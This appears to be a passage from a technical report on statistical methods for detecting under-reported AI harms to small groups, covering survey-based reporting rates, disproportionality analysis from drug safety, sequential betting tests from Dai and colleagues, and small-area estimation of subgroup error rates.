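The assumption about symptoms may well be wrong for AI harms, since a transcription system might handle a pause worse when the speaker stammers. Shanmugam and colleagues show that the method underestimates the gap between groups if the more affected group's risk is higher by a constant factor at the same symptoms. In that case, the agency could still treat the sixfold difference as a minimum. But the method can't find people who have no record, such as women who never go to a hospital or claimants who give up before the interview.

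It also needs a lot of data. The main estimates came from a national sample of 33.1 million visits. In a second dataset of 293,297 visits to one Boston hospital, the differences between racial groups were much noisier and the groups ranked in a slightly different order.

Differences in reporting also affect any test that compares groups by their reports. Dai and colleagues' test requires an assumption about how much the ratio of reports to harms varies between groups, and they call estimating reporting rates a research challenge of its own.

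### Asking members of the group

The most direct approach is to survey a random sample of the group and ask whether the harm happened to them and whether they reported it. Suppose the association surveys 500 of the 4,000 stammering claimants and finds that five have lost a benefit because of a garbled transcript, and that one of them complained. The estimated reporting rate would be 20%, but the 95% interval would run from 0.5% to 72%.

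The association can do better by using the survey only to estimate how many people were harmed, then comparing that number with the complaints on file. Five people harmed out of 500 surveyed implies 40 among the 4,000, with an interval of roughly 13 to 93. If the agency's files hold four genuine complaints for the year, the reporting rate is about 10%, with a range of 4% to 31% from sampling error. Asking about garbled answers as well as lost benefits would provide more cases, although people probably report minor problems less often than serious ones.

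People also under-report harms in surveys. *Can men's violence reporting behavior be improved?* (2025), a trial with couples in Tanzania, notes that women's own accounts of partner violence tend to be more reliable than police or hospital records, but that some women stay silent for fear of retaliation. *Nothing but the truth* (2020) describes a face-to-face survey in Burkina Faso in which only 0.78% of 10,009 women said they had ever experienced severe physical violence, probably a large underestimate. A claimant might similarly hide a problem from an interviewer she associates with the benefits agency.

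A *list experiment* lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing what happened to them. Half the respondents see a few harmless statements and say how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half do the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. This method is too imprecise for rare harms in small groups. With 250 people in each half, and counts that typically vary by about one from person to person, the margin of error is around 18 percentage points, which is far too wide to detect a harm that affects 1% of people.

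A reporting rate can also go out of date suddenly. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2013 North Dakota stopped requiring reports of crashes without injuries or deaths. Recorded collisions with wildlife fell from 3,488 a year to 133. An AI company that moves its complaint button could cause a similar drop, so the association should repeat the survey after any such change.

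### Hiding known cases

An analyst can test an estimation method by deleting some confirmed cases, running the method on what remains and checking whether it recovers the true total. Bello and colleagues trained models to recognise collisions with animals from other details in 4.9 million crash records from four US states, then tested the estimated totals in this way, against reporting gaps they had introduced themselves.

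In the simplest test, which used data from the same state as the training data, the estimated share of animal collisions was within 0.1 percentage points of the recorded share. A model trained in one state could still rank another state's crashes by how likely they were to involve an animal, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. An analyst who trains a model on a large group and uses it to count harms in a small one may therefore get the count wrong.

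Recovering deleted cases is also easier than finding cases that were never recorded. If the analyst deletes complaints at random, the remaining ones resemble those she deleted, but people who never complain may differ from people who do. Similarly, a model of crash records cannot find a crash that nobody reported. Bello and colleagues cite a decade in Montana when the transport department counted 60,858 animal carcasses and the highway patrol logged 23,718 collisions.

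Partial evidence can sometimes help with unrecorded cases. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), an earlier version of the partner-violence study, applied the same method to 448,000 comments on news sites. Several people rated each comment, and it was labeled toxic only if a majority called it toxic. Among the comments without that label, those with the highest predicted probability of being toxic had been called toxic by more raters. This is some evidence that the model was detecting abuse that the majority vote had missed.

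For a small group, the same idea is most useful for measuring the capture rate. If the association sends ten confirmed reports to an incident database and three appear there, the capture rate for its reports is about 30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%. This estimate is imprecise, but it requires no assumptions about neighbours or symptoms.

### When the group is tiny

In a hypothetical group of 300, the system has harmed six people. One organisation knows of three of them and another knows of two. Even if the lists are independent, they will by chance share no cases 20% of the time, one case 60% of the time and two cases 20% of the time. Chapman's correction would then estimate the total at 11, 5 or 3, respectively.

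| Method | What it needs | What it estimates | With a few hundred people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | Two independent lists with cases the analyst can match | Total cases that could have entered a list | One match more or less changes everything |
| Repeat reports | Several people reporting the same problem | Time until the first report | Possible only for shared faults |
| Spatial model | A harm that also affects neighbouring places | Where unreported harm is likely | Misses harms specific to the group |
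| Unlabelled records | Detailed records on everybody | Ratio of harm between groups | Usually too noisy |
| Survey | Contact with members of the group | Harm rate and reporting rate | Can include everyone |

Surveys are the one method that is easier with a small group, because an association can try to contact every member. Suppose it contacts all 300 members, 240 answer, and five of those have lost a benefit. There is no sampling error, but the 60 who did not answer leave the total uncertain. Manski's worst-case bounds put it between five, if none of the 60 lost a benefit, and 65, if all of them did. Calling those 60 people again would probably narrow that range more than any statistical model.

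If a survey is impossible, the analyst may have to use a larger group's reporting rate and allow for error. Neighbourhoods in New York differed threefold in how fast they reported the same kinds of tree problem, so it seems reasonable to assume the rate could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the larger group's rate is 10%, four reports would then imply that between 13 and 120 people were harmed.

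## Finding over-represented groups in incoming reports

An analyst who can't determine a group's reporting rate can still compare its reports with everyone else's. The analyst can check whether an unusually large share of the group's complaints concern one harm, which is how drug regulators have screened for side effects since the late 1990s. The analyst can also check whether the group files more complaints about that harm than its share of users would suggest. Dai and colleagues built a test on this second comparison that an administrator can run after every new report.

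### Comparing the contents of reports

Nobody knows exactly how many people take each drug, so a database of suspected side effects can't show how often they occur. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) says this is why analysts use disproportionality instead. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed a simple measure of disproportionality using Britain's Yellow Card reports. They divided the share of a drug's reports that describe a particular reaction by the same share for other drugs. For AI harms, the same calculation can be done with a group of users in place of the drug.

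Suppose a benefits agency has received 10,000 complaints of every kind. Claimants who stammer sent 200 of them, and six of those describe losing a benefit because of a garbled transcript. Of the other 9,800 complaints, 30 describe the same problem.

**proportional reporting ratio = (6 ÷ 200) ÷ (30 ÷ 9,800) = 9.8**

A second agency also holds 10,000 complaints, but only five come from claimants who speak through an electronic voice aid. One of those five describes a garbled transcript, as do 30 of the other 9,995, so the ratio of the two proportions is 67. That ratio is based on a single complaint, yet it is nearly seven times as high as the ratio based on six.

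A measure called the *information component* corrects for this with shrinkage. The analyst first works out how many reports to expect if the group and the harm were unrelated. For the claimants who stammer, that is 200 × 36 ÷ 10,000, or 0.72. She then applies a formula from Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*:

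**information component = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5))**

A component of zero means the group sent as many reports of the harm as expected. Each extra point means a doubling of the ratio of actual to expected reports, after 0.5 is added to both counts. Adding 0.5 has the same effect as including earlier data in which half a report was expected and half a report arrived. It pulls the component towards zero, strongly when there is one report and only slightly when there are six. A single report can't raise the component above log₂ 3, or about 1.6, however small the expected count.

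| | Claimants who stammer | Claimants with a voice aid |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of the harm, in the group | 6 of 200 | 1 of 5 |
| Reports of the harm, elsewhere | 30 of 9,800 | 30 of 9,995 |
| Expected in the group | 0.72 | 0.016 |
| Proportional reporting ratio | 9.8 | 67 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 4.1 to 23 | 11 to 399 |
| Information component | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Lower 95% limit for the component | 1.0 | −2.2 |

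The interval for the ratio does not solve the problem. Its lower end is higher for the voice-aid group, because the usual formula relies on an approximation that fails with one case. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) warns that such approximations can produce too many false discoveries. Analysts therefore add a minimum count. Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from the expected ones. A study in the European Medicines Agency's catalogue required three reports and an interval for the ratio with a lower end above 1.

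*A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* provides the formula for the component's lower limits in the table, and treats a limit above zero as a potential signal if there are at least three reports. The three-report minimum is almost redundant, because two reports can never lift the limit above zero, and three do so only if the analyst expected fewer than about a third of a report. If a group sends only one or two reports of a serious harm, somebody therefore needs to read them, because the formula can't flag the group.

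Most signals reflect harms that are already known. Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Known side effects accounted for 70% of them, and another 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

### What disproportionality misses

The ratio needs no population count because it compares complaints only with other complaints from the same group. If the agency had half as many claimants who stammer, or if they were half as willing to complain about anything, the agency would expect about three garbled transcripts among 100 complaints from them, and the ratio would still be 9.8. This makes the ratio attractive for a small population whose exposure and reporting rate are both unknown.

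The same cancellation hides the problem when a system treats a group worse in every way. If claimants who stammer suffer five times the usual rate of late payments, lost letters and garbled transcripts, they will send five times as many complaints of each kind, and the ratio will be 1. The ratio can also be high when there is no excess of harm. If a stammering association collects complaints only about transcripts, every report it sends the agency will name that harm, which raises the ratio for transcripts.

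Reports from other groups also affect a group's ratio. Suppose a newspaper campaign prompts 300 people with strong regional accents to complain about garbled transcripts. The rest of the database now holds 330 such complaints out of 10,100, and the ratio for claimants who stammer falls from 9.8 to 0.9, although nothing has changed for them. Drug-safety analysts call this *masking*. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in the World Health Organization's database. Reports of muscle breakdown in people taking statins were so numerous that the same reaction to venlafaxine, an antidepressant, did not stand out until 2010. Without the statin reports, it would have stood out in 2003.

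Publicity can also create a signal. Until 1998 the same database held one report linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper claimed a connection, there were 42, compared with an expected 0.4.

For small populations, the most useful finding in Fusaroli and colleagues is that a subgroup can show a signal that is absent from the full data. Across all ages, the antibiotic ceftriaxone had 297 reports of hepatitis, fewer than the expected 350. But there were 58 reports among patients aged 75 to 86, where 34 were expected, and 31 among older patients, where 13 were expected. The product information now lists hepatitis. *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males* similarly describes a signal for the combined drug that appeared in reports from men but not in the database as a whole. An analyst who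 looked at subgroups only after finding an overall signal would have missed both.

Checking more subgroups also produces more false alarms. Fusaroli and colleagues point out that shrinkage reduces false positives but does not keep them below any stated level. If an analyst expects an average of a third of a report from a group, three or more will arrive by chance about 0.5% of the time. Across 100 such groups, she should expect about one false alarm for every two new sets of data.

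### Testing after every report

Vaccine monitors faced the problem of repeated looks long before AI researchers did. The Vaccine Safety Datalink links the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with several health insurers that also provide care, and can follow vaccinated people through their medical records. The Datalink has run near-real-time checks on new vaccines since 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* describes the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, as a common method for such checks.

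Each time an analyst looks at the data, MaxSPRT measures how much better an excess risk explains them than no excess does. Suppose doctors have recorded six cases of a reaction when the background rate predicts one. A sixfold risk fits these data best, and under a Poisson model six cases are about 314 times as probable at that risk as at the background rate. The analyst compares the logarithm of this number, 5.75, with a critical value. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that she must calculate the critical value before surveillance starts, from the number of looks she plans and the cases she expects at each. She can then look every week without raising the overall false-alarm rate.

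MaxSPRT needs a background rate. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, for instance, estimated how often each illness normally occurs, then ran the test monthly on data from the vaccinated population. No comparable figure exists for benefits lost through garbled transcripts. Dai and colleagues replace the background rate with the reference share, which an administrator may be able to get from application records or a survey.

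The test considers only reports of one specified harm. For each group, the null hypothesis is that the group's share of those reports is no more than β times its reference share. The administrator chooses β according to how much over-representation she will tolerate. If a group makes up 2% of users and β is 1.5, the test looks for evidence that the group is sending more than 3% of the reports.

Over-representation could mean that the system harms the group more often, or that its members complain more readily. To connect reports with harm, Dai and colleagues define a *report-to-incidence ratio*, the number of reports divided by the number of harmed people. Unlike the reporting rate, it includes mistaken reports from people the system did not harm. If 100 people lose a benefit and the agency receives ten genuine reports and two mistaken ones, the ratio is 0.12.

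Now suppose the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the ratio for all users. The group's relative risk, its harm rate divided by the overall harm rate, then has a minimum. A harm rate equals reports per person divided by the report-to-incidence ratio, so

**relative risk = (group's reports per member ÷ all reports per user) × (overall report-to-incidence ratio ÷ group's ratio)**

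By Bayes' theorem, the part in the first brackets equals the group's share of reports divided by its reference share. (A group with 2% of the users and 6% of the reports files three times as many reports per head.) If the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, this part is at least β. The other part is at least 1/*b* by assumption. Multiplying them gives

**relative risk ≥ β ÷ *b***

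If no group over-reports by more than 25%, *b* is 1.25, and a group over-represented by a factor of 1.75 has at least 1.4 times the average risk. To flag only groups with at least 1.2 times the average risk while allowing for 50% over-reporting, an administrator would set β at 1.8.

The report shares can also give a minimum for the harm rate itself, if the administrator knows how often harmed and unharmed members of the group report. Let *t* be the reporting rate of harmed members and *f* that of unharmed members, both as multiples of the average rate for the whole population. If *t* is larger than *f*, the group's harm rate is at least (β − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*). Dai and colleagues give an example with β at 1.5, *t* at 2 and *f* at 1, which implies that the system harms at least half the group. That result assumes harmed members are only twice as likely to report as unharmed members. At the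 benefits agency, one in a thousand claimants files a report, but one in ten harmed claimants does, so *t* is 100. If no unharmed claimants report, *f* is 0, and the same β gives a minimum of 1.5%.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Dai and colleagues' preferred test works like a series of bets. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary £1 and stakes some of it on the next report coming from that group. The odds are such that, if the null hypothesis is true, she cannot expect to make money. After each report, she updates her wealth:

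**new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (*x* − β × reference share))**

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. For the group with 2% of users and β at 1.5, a full bet multiplies the wealth by 1.97 when the group reports and by 0.97 when someone else does. The average multiplier is 1 if the group's true share of reports is 3%, and below 1 if its share is smaller.

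A result called Ville's inequality says that in a game like this, the chance of *ever* turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. The administrator can therefore check after each report, for as long as she likes, and raise the alarm at £20 with no more than a 5% risk of a false one. When she tests several groups, she multiplies the target by their number. Dai and colleagues keep the account in natural logarithms, so with false-alarm limit α the threshold is

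**ln(number of groups ÷ α)**

She must choose each bet before seeing the report it applies to. Dai and colleagues set the bet, λ, with a standard learning rule called the *online Newton step*, which raises λ after reports from the group and lowers it after others. Let *d* be *x* minus β times the reference share. The rule computes *z* = *d* ÷ (1 + λ*d*) and adds 2.22 × *z* ÷ (1 + the sum of all *z*² so far) to λ. If the result is below 0, the rule sets λ to 0, and if it is above 1, the rule sets λ to 1.

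Suppose the 2% group sends every tenth report, five times its reference share. The bet, λ, starts at zero and stays there for the first nine reports. The tenth report comes from the group and raises λ to 1, but it wins nothing because the bet was still zero when it arrived. After that, λ falls slightly with each report from outside the group and returns to 1 with each report from the group.

| Reports so far | From the group | Expected at its reference share | Wealth | Enough for a flag when testing |
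|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | £1 | – |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | £3.30 | – |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | £18 | – |
| 110 | 11 | 2.2 | £26 | 1 group (£20) |
| 170 | 17 | 3.4 | £229 | 10 groups (£200) |
| 230 | 23 | 4.6 | about £2,100 | 100 groups (£2,000) |

If λ had been 1 from the start, the group would have crossed the £200 line at the 140th report instead of the 170th, so learning how much to bet delayed the crossing by about 30 reports.

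Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a *sequential Z-test*, which counts the group's reports and flags the group when the count exceeds the number expected under the null hypothesis by a wide enough margin. The "finite-sample" version is valid from the first report, but its margin allows for the largest variance any share could have. With ten groups and 170 reports, it would need 35 reports from the 2% group to flag it. The "asymptotic" version uses the much smaller variance of a 3% share and would need only 16. Its guarantee is approximate and holds only once there are many reports, so Dai and colleagues apply it only after a minimum number have arrived.

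### Correcting for many groups

Multiplying the target by the number of groups is called the *Bonferroni correction*. It splits the permitted 5% risk equally between the groups, and it works even if they overlap, so a woman who stammers can count in three groups at once. In ordinary testing, the correction can require much more data. Here, each tenfold increase in the number of groups requires about 60 more reports, as shown in the table, because wealth grows exponentially when a group is over-represented. Dai and colleagues found that the correction made relatively little difference on real vaccine reports.

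Other corrections are less strict. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of pooling evidence when an auditor only needs to know whether something is wrong. One method raises the alarm when the average of the groups' wealths reaches £20. With ten groups, that happens when their wealths total £200, which is never later than when one group reaches £200 alone. If a new software version slightly harms all ten, the average may reach £20 long before any single group reaches £200. But the alarm doesn't identify a group, and a small population needs to know whether it is the one affected. The paper also studies multiplying the wealths, which is faster when many groups are affected. Multiplying is better suited to audits with a separate stream of data for each group than to a reporting system, where every report changes all the wealths together.

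An administrator who can tolerate a few false flags could control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), on finding unwanted behaviour in AI models, draws on a procedure called e-BH that controls this rate using betting wealth. With 100 groups and a 5% limit, a group flagged alone still needs £2,000, but if ten groups have at least £200 each, the administrator can flag all ten. A small group with moderate evidence is therefore easier to flag when other groups have strong evidence.

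Any correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the analyst made. *Post-marketing safety surveillance of tetanus, diphtheria, and acellular pertussis (Tdap) vaccine* controls the false discovery rate at 5% within each subgroup analysis (by age, sex and pregnancy), but states that this does not control the error rate across all the subgroup analyses combined.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

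Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on a harm that doctors had already confirmed. They took COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis from the US vaccine reporting system and ran the tests on them in the order they had arrived. The 29 groups were based on age, sex and combinations of the two. The reference shares came from government figures on vaccine coverage. These figures gave age and sex only separately, so the researchers multiplied the age and sex shares to get the combinations, which assumes the same balance of men and women at every age.

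They set α at 10% and began with β at 2. Any increase in the rate of myocarditis would be unacceptable, so β only had to allow for mistaken reports. They assumed that no group made these at more than twice the average rate of all reporting. They then repeated the tests at higher values of β, which is statistically valid and gives some idea of how severe the harm is. In every test, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to cross the threshold.

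| β | Asymptotic Z-test | Betting test | Finite-sample Z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) |
| 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 80 (5 April) | 111 (20 April) |

The betting test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, after 241 to 302 reports, between 8 and 15 May. Regulators had authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds only around 10 May, so the delay is partly due to when the boys became exposed. The finite-sample Z-test flagged them on 30 May at the earliest.

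The researchers shuffled the reports 100 times to see how much the results depended on their order. With β set to 2, the asymptotic test flagged at least one group within the first 100 reports in every shuffle. The betting test did so in about 80 shuffles and the finite-sample test in about 20.

The test gave a clear answer from few reports, but the experiment had advantages that an AI monitor would lack. The researchers already knew which harm to select. They suggest that an administrator in early 2021 might have chosen myocarditis after reading the first case studies, but the test itself doesn't identify which harm to examine. Myocarditis is also more common in young men even without a vaccine, and comparing their share of reports with their share of vaccinations can't separate that background rate from the vaccine's effect. For this reason, vaccine monitors normally compare reports with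 the historical rate of the illness. Finally, the experiment shows that the test can be fast, but men aged 18 to 29 are a large group, so it may not be fast for a small population.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The mortgage experiment was harder. In 2021, journalists at the Markup found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals from 2019, even between applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints from rejected applicants could have revealed these disparities. They took about 183,000 applications to three of the largest lenders and defined the harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They grouped applicants by race, sex and age and removed every group with less than 0.1% of applicants, which left 115 groups.

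No complaints existed, so they simulated complaints under three assumptions about who would report. In the "correlated" model, applicants with healthy finances reported a refusal 90% of the time, and those with progressively worse finances did so 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. In the "all denials" model, every refused applicant reported. In the "anti-correlated" model, applicants with the worst finances, who had the least reason to complain, reported 90% of the time, and those with healthy finances 10%. The table gives the average number of reports, over 100 random orderings, before the betting test flagged its first group. That group's average true relative risk is in brackets.

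| β | Correlated | All denials | Anti-correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

Even when most complaints came from people with weak finances, the groups that the betting test flagged had on average at least 1.65 times the overall risk, which is much higher than the proof guarantees. The most over-reporting group had a report-to-incidence ratio 1.4 times the average in the correlated model, 2.3 times in the all-denials model and 2.7 times in the anti-correlated model. Dividing even the highest β, 1.8, by 2.3 or 2.7 gives a minimum relative risk below 1, which is no evidence of extra harm. The test did well because the groups that reported most also happened to be the ones the lenders refused most,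 which an administrator could not have known from the complaints.

The asymptotic Z-test was faster but less reliable. With β at 1.6 and anti-correlated reporting, it raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, for groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05. The finite-sample version was so slow that, with β at 1.8 and correlated reporting, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of the 100 trials. Dai and colleagues recommend the betting test as a compromise, with β set low at first and raised if the alarm comes quickly.

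### Why small groups come last

The experiment excluded groups with less than 0.1% of applicants, or fewer than about 183 people. This made it manageable, but someone monitoring small populations would want to find those groups.

Including them might not have helped much. Dai and colleagues note that both kinds of test should find the larger of two equally over-represented groups first. The table assumes that each group sends three times its reference share of reports, with ten groups, β at 1.5, a 5% false-alarm limit and a full bet from the start.

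| Group's share of users | Its share of reports | Total reports needed, roughly | Reports from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| 2% | 6% | 440 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 9,100 | 27 |

The two smaller groups need about the same number of their own reports, but the smallest reaches that number only after thousands of other people have complained. Claimants who stammer are about 0.4% of all claimants. At five times the ordinary rate of harm, they would send five of the incident database's 255 reports each year. The test would then take around two years and nine months to flag them among ten groups, or a year and a half if the administrator tested them alone, and the vendor may have replaced the software by then.

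A very small group might never send enough reports to be flagged. A report from the group at most doubles the wealth, because λ can't exceed 1, and the first report earns nothing. Reaching £200 therefore takes at least nine reports from the group, even if no other group's reports arrive in between. If a system harms six people in a group of 300, a test monitoring ten groups can't flag that group, even if all six complain.

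The limit on λ can be raised without losing the false-alarm guarantee, as long as the wealth can't become negative. Suppose a group with 0.1% of users sends 2% of reports, 20 times its reference share. With λ at 1, the test needs about 430 reports, including nine from the group. With λ at 12, it needs about 160, including three from the group. But a large bet can lose money on a milder harm. With λ at 12, the wealth would tend to shrink if the group sent only three times its reference share. An administrator could split the starting £1 between a small bet and a large one and add up the results. At worst, the successful half would then have to grow by twice the factor needed without the split.

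Under-reporting is harder to overcome. Suppose the system harms claimants who stammer at five times the ordinary rate, but their report-to-incidence ratio is a quarter of everyone else's. They will send only about 1.25 times their reference share of reports. With the threshold β at 1.5, the null hypothesis is true, so collecting more reports makes a flag less likely. Raising β to guard against over-reporting makes groups that under-report even harder to flag.

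One remedy is to give each group its own β, since the proof doesn't require *b* to be above 1. If a survey or another source shows that a group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most half the average, *b* is 0.5, and a β of 0.75 is enough to establish a relative risk of 1.5. The group could then trigger an alarm while sending fewer reports than expected from its share of users. The reliability of this approach depends on how accurate the estimate of under-reporting is.

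An error in the reference share causes a similar problem. Dai and colleagues assume that the administrator knows this share, though they say it could be estimated and allowed to change over time. If the agency counts only the 1,000 claimants who have told it that they stammer but accepts reports from all 4,000 who do, the group will seem four times over-represented even when the system is fair. The test will almost certainly flag the group eventually, because the false-alarm guarantee covers chance variation but not errors in the data.

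The basic model also assumes that reports are independent, but outreach can prompt several at once. If a radio programme about stammering led to nine complaints in a row, that would be just enough to flag the group when ten groups are being tested. Dai and colleagues say the test can relax this assumption, but the administrator would have to model how reports cluster. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* adds that sequential methods usually assume earlier data will not change. If the agency later removes duplicates or learns that a complaint concerned a clerk's mistake, the recalculated wealth may never have crossed the line.

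Groups can also be defined by product instead of demographics. Dai and colleagues suggest testing batches of a medicine, and the agency could test versions of its transcription software in the same way. If one version handled 20% of interviews but accounts for 60% of the garbled transcripts, about 30 reports would be enough to flag it. When a fault harms many other people as well as a small population, this could be much faster than waiting for enough reports from that population alone.

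## Estimating error rates from small samples

An auditor may still be able to estimate a system's error rate for a group that sends too few complaints to trigger any test. She checks a sample of the system's decisions and *labels* each one right or wrong. She knows how many people she checked, so she doesn't need a reporting rate or a reference share. But even a large sample may include only 20 members of a small group.

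She also needs the sample to be random. Reusing decisions that staff reviewed because somebody complained would bias the result. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated for satisfaction. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then calculated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

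### Raw rates exaggerate gaps between groups

The error rate in a random sample is correct on average, but the gap between the worst group and the best is too large on average. Suppose a system makes an error for exactly 5% of people in each of 30 groups, and an auditor checks 20 people from each. Some samples will almost certainly contain no errors, and about 90% of the time the worst will contain three or more, a rate of at least 15%. The audit would then show a gap of at least 15 percentage points between groups with the same true error rate.

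Ratios are even less stable. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) use a measure based on the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' chances of the same outcome. If one group has no cases, the ratio is infinite. They compared estimates of the logarithm from 1% of a set of US census records with estimates from all of the records. The raw estimates from the 1% sample were off by 2.1 on average, so the ratio was wrong by a factor of about eight.

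A difference between just two groups can also be misleading. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, drew samples of 50 to 200 labelled cases from four datasets and measured the gap in *true positive rate*, the share of real positive cases that a system identifies. Many estimates were two or three times the true gap, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign, which would have led an auditor to misidentify the group with the lower rate.

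Larger samples solve the problem, but they can need to be very large. In one of Ji and colleagues' simulations, the smaller group makes up a fifth of the data, a fifth of the cases in each group are actual positives, and the two groups' true positive rates are 95% and 90%. An auditor needs at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of estimating this five-point gap to within one point.

### A weighted average

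Small-area estimation offers a way to improve a group's estimate without more labels from that group. Fay and Herriot published the standard model in 1979, in a paper on estimating incomes in small places from census data. As Kawano and colleagues describe it, the model combines what the auditor observed in the group with what she would have predicted from other groups:

**estimate = weight × group's own rate + (1 − weight) × predicted rate**

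**weight = between-group variance ÷ (between-group variance + sampling variance)**

The between-group variance measures how much true rates differ from the predicted ones. The sampling variance measures how much a group's observed rate is likely to differ from its true rate by chance, and it falls as the sample grows. A group's estimate therefore stays close to its observed rate when its sample is large and moves most of the way to the predicted rate when its sample is small.

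Suppose the benefits agency checks a random sample of interview transcripts for wrong dates or amounts. Overall, 5% of claimants have such an error, and the true rates of different groups vary around 5% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The sample includes 20 claimants who speak through an electronic voice aid, and four of them have an error, a raw rate of 20%.

The between-group variance is 0.02², or 0.0004. At the overall rate, the sampling variance for 20 people is 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 20, or 0.0024. The weight is therefore 0.0004 ÷ 0.0028, or about 0.14, and the estimate is 0.14 × 20% + 0.86 × 5%, or about 7%. If the agency had found 80 errors among 400 claimants, the raw rate would also be 20%, but the weight would be 0.77 and the estimate about 17%.

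The estimate depends on how much groups differ as well as on the sample size. All the estimates in this table start from a raw rate of 20% and an overall rate of 5%.

| People checked | Groups vary by 1 point | Groups vary by 2 points | Groups vary by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6% | 7.2% | 12.7% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 400 | 11.9% | 16.6% | 19.3% |

Shrinkage biases each group's estimate towards the average, but makes it vary much less from sample to sample. If the assumptions hold, the typical error for a group of 20 falls from 4.9 percentage points to 1.9. That is an average over many groups, so the estimate for any particular group may not improve.

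The calculation also changes if the group itself is tiny. If only 25 claimants use a voice aid, the 20 the auditor checked are most of the group, and she is uncertain only about the other five. Kawano and colleagues include a correction for this, which would raise the estimate from 7% to about 12%. If she checked all 25, she would not need any shrinkage. The correction applies only to errors that have already happened to those 25 people. For predicting how the system will treat future members of the group, the 20 she checked are still a small sample.

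### Where the two variances come from

An auditor could calculate the sampling variance from the group's own rate instead of the overall rate, but this works badly in small samples. If none of 20 people had an error, the calculated variance would be zero, so the group's own rate would get a weight of 1 and the estimate would be 0% despite the small sample. With four errors, the high raw rate implies a larger variance, and the estimate shrinks too far, to 5.7%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates one variance from all groups together and divides it by each group's sample size. In the paper's tests, intervals based on this pooled variance contained the true rate about as often as they should, while those based on each group's own data contained it too rarely.

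The between-group variance is harder to estimate. When every group has the same sample size, the method that Herlihy and colleagues use amounts to a subtraction:

**between-group variance = variance of the raw rates − sampling variance**

With 20 people per group, the agency's raw rates would have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, and sampling alone would produce 4.9, so true differences between groups make up only a small part of the spread. With 30 such groups, subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance would give zero or a negative number about a third of the time. The formula then sets the variance between groups to zero, and every group gets the same estimate, including the one with four errors in 20. Kawano and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging over a range of plausible variances instead of relying on one estimate.

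### When a test and an estimate disagree

If the true error rate for claimants with a voice aid were 5%, the chance of four or more errors in 20 would be 0.016. That is well below the usual 5% significance level, so a test would flag the group. Yet the shrunken estimate is only 7%, which an agency might consider too close to average to investigate.

The two results are answers to different questions. The test measures only how surprising the data would be if the true rate were exactly 5%, not whether a much higher rate is plausible. The shrinkage model assumes that true rates are rarely more than four percentage points from 5%, which makes a true rate of 20% practically impossible. Under that assumption, the best explanation is that the group has a somewhat raised rate and, by chance, also had more errors than that rate would usually produce. At a true rate of 7%, for example, four or more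 errors would occur about 5% of the time.

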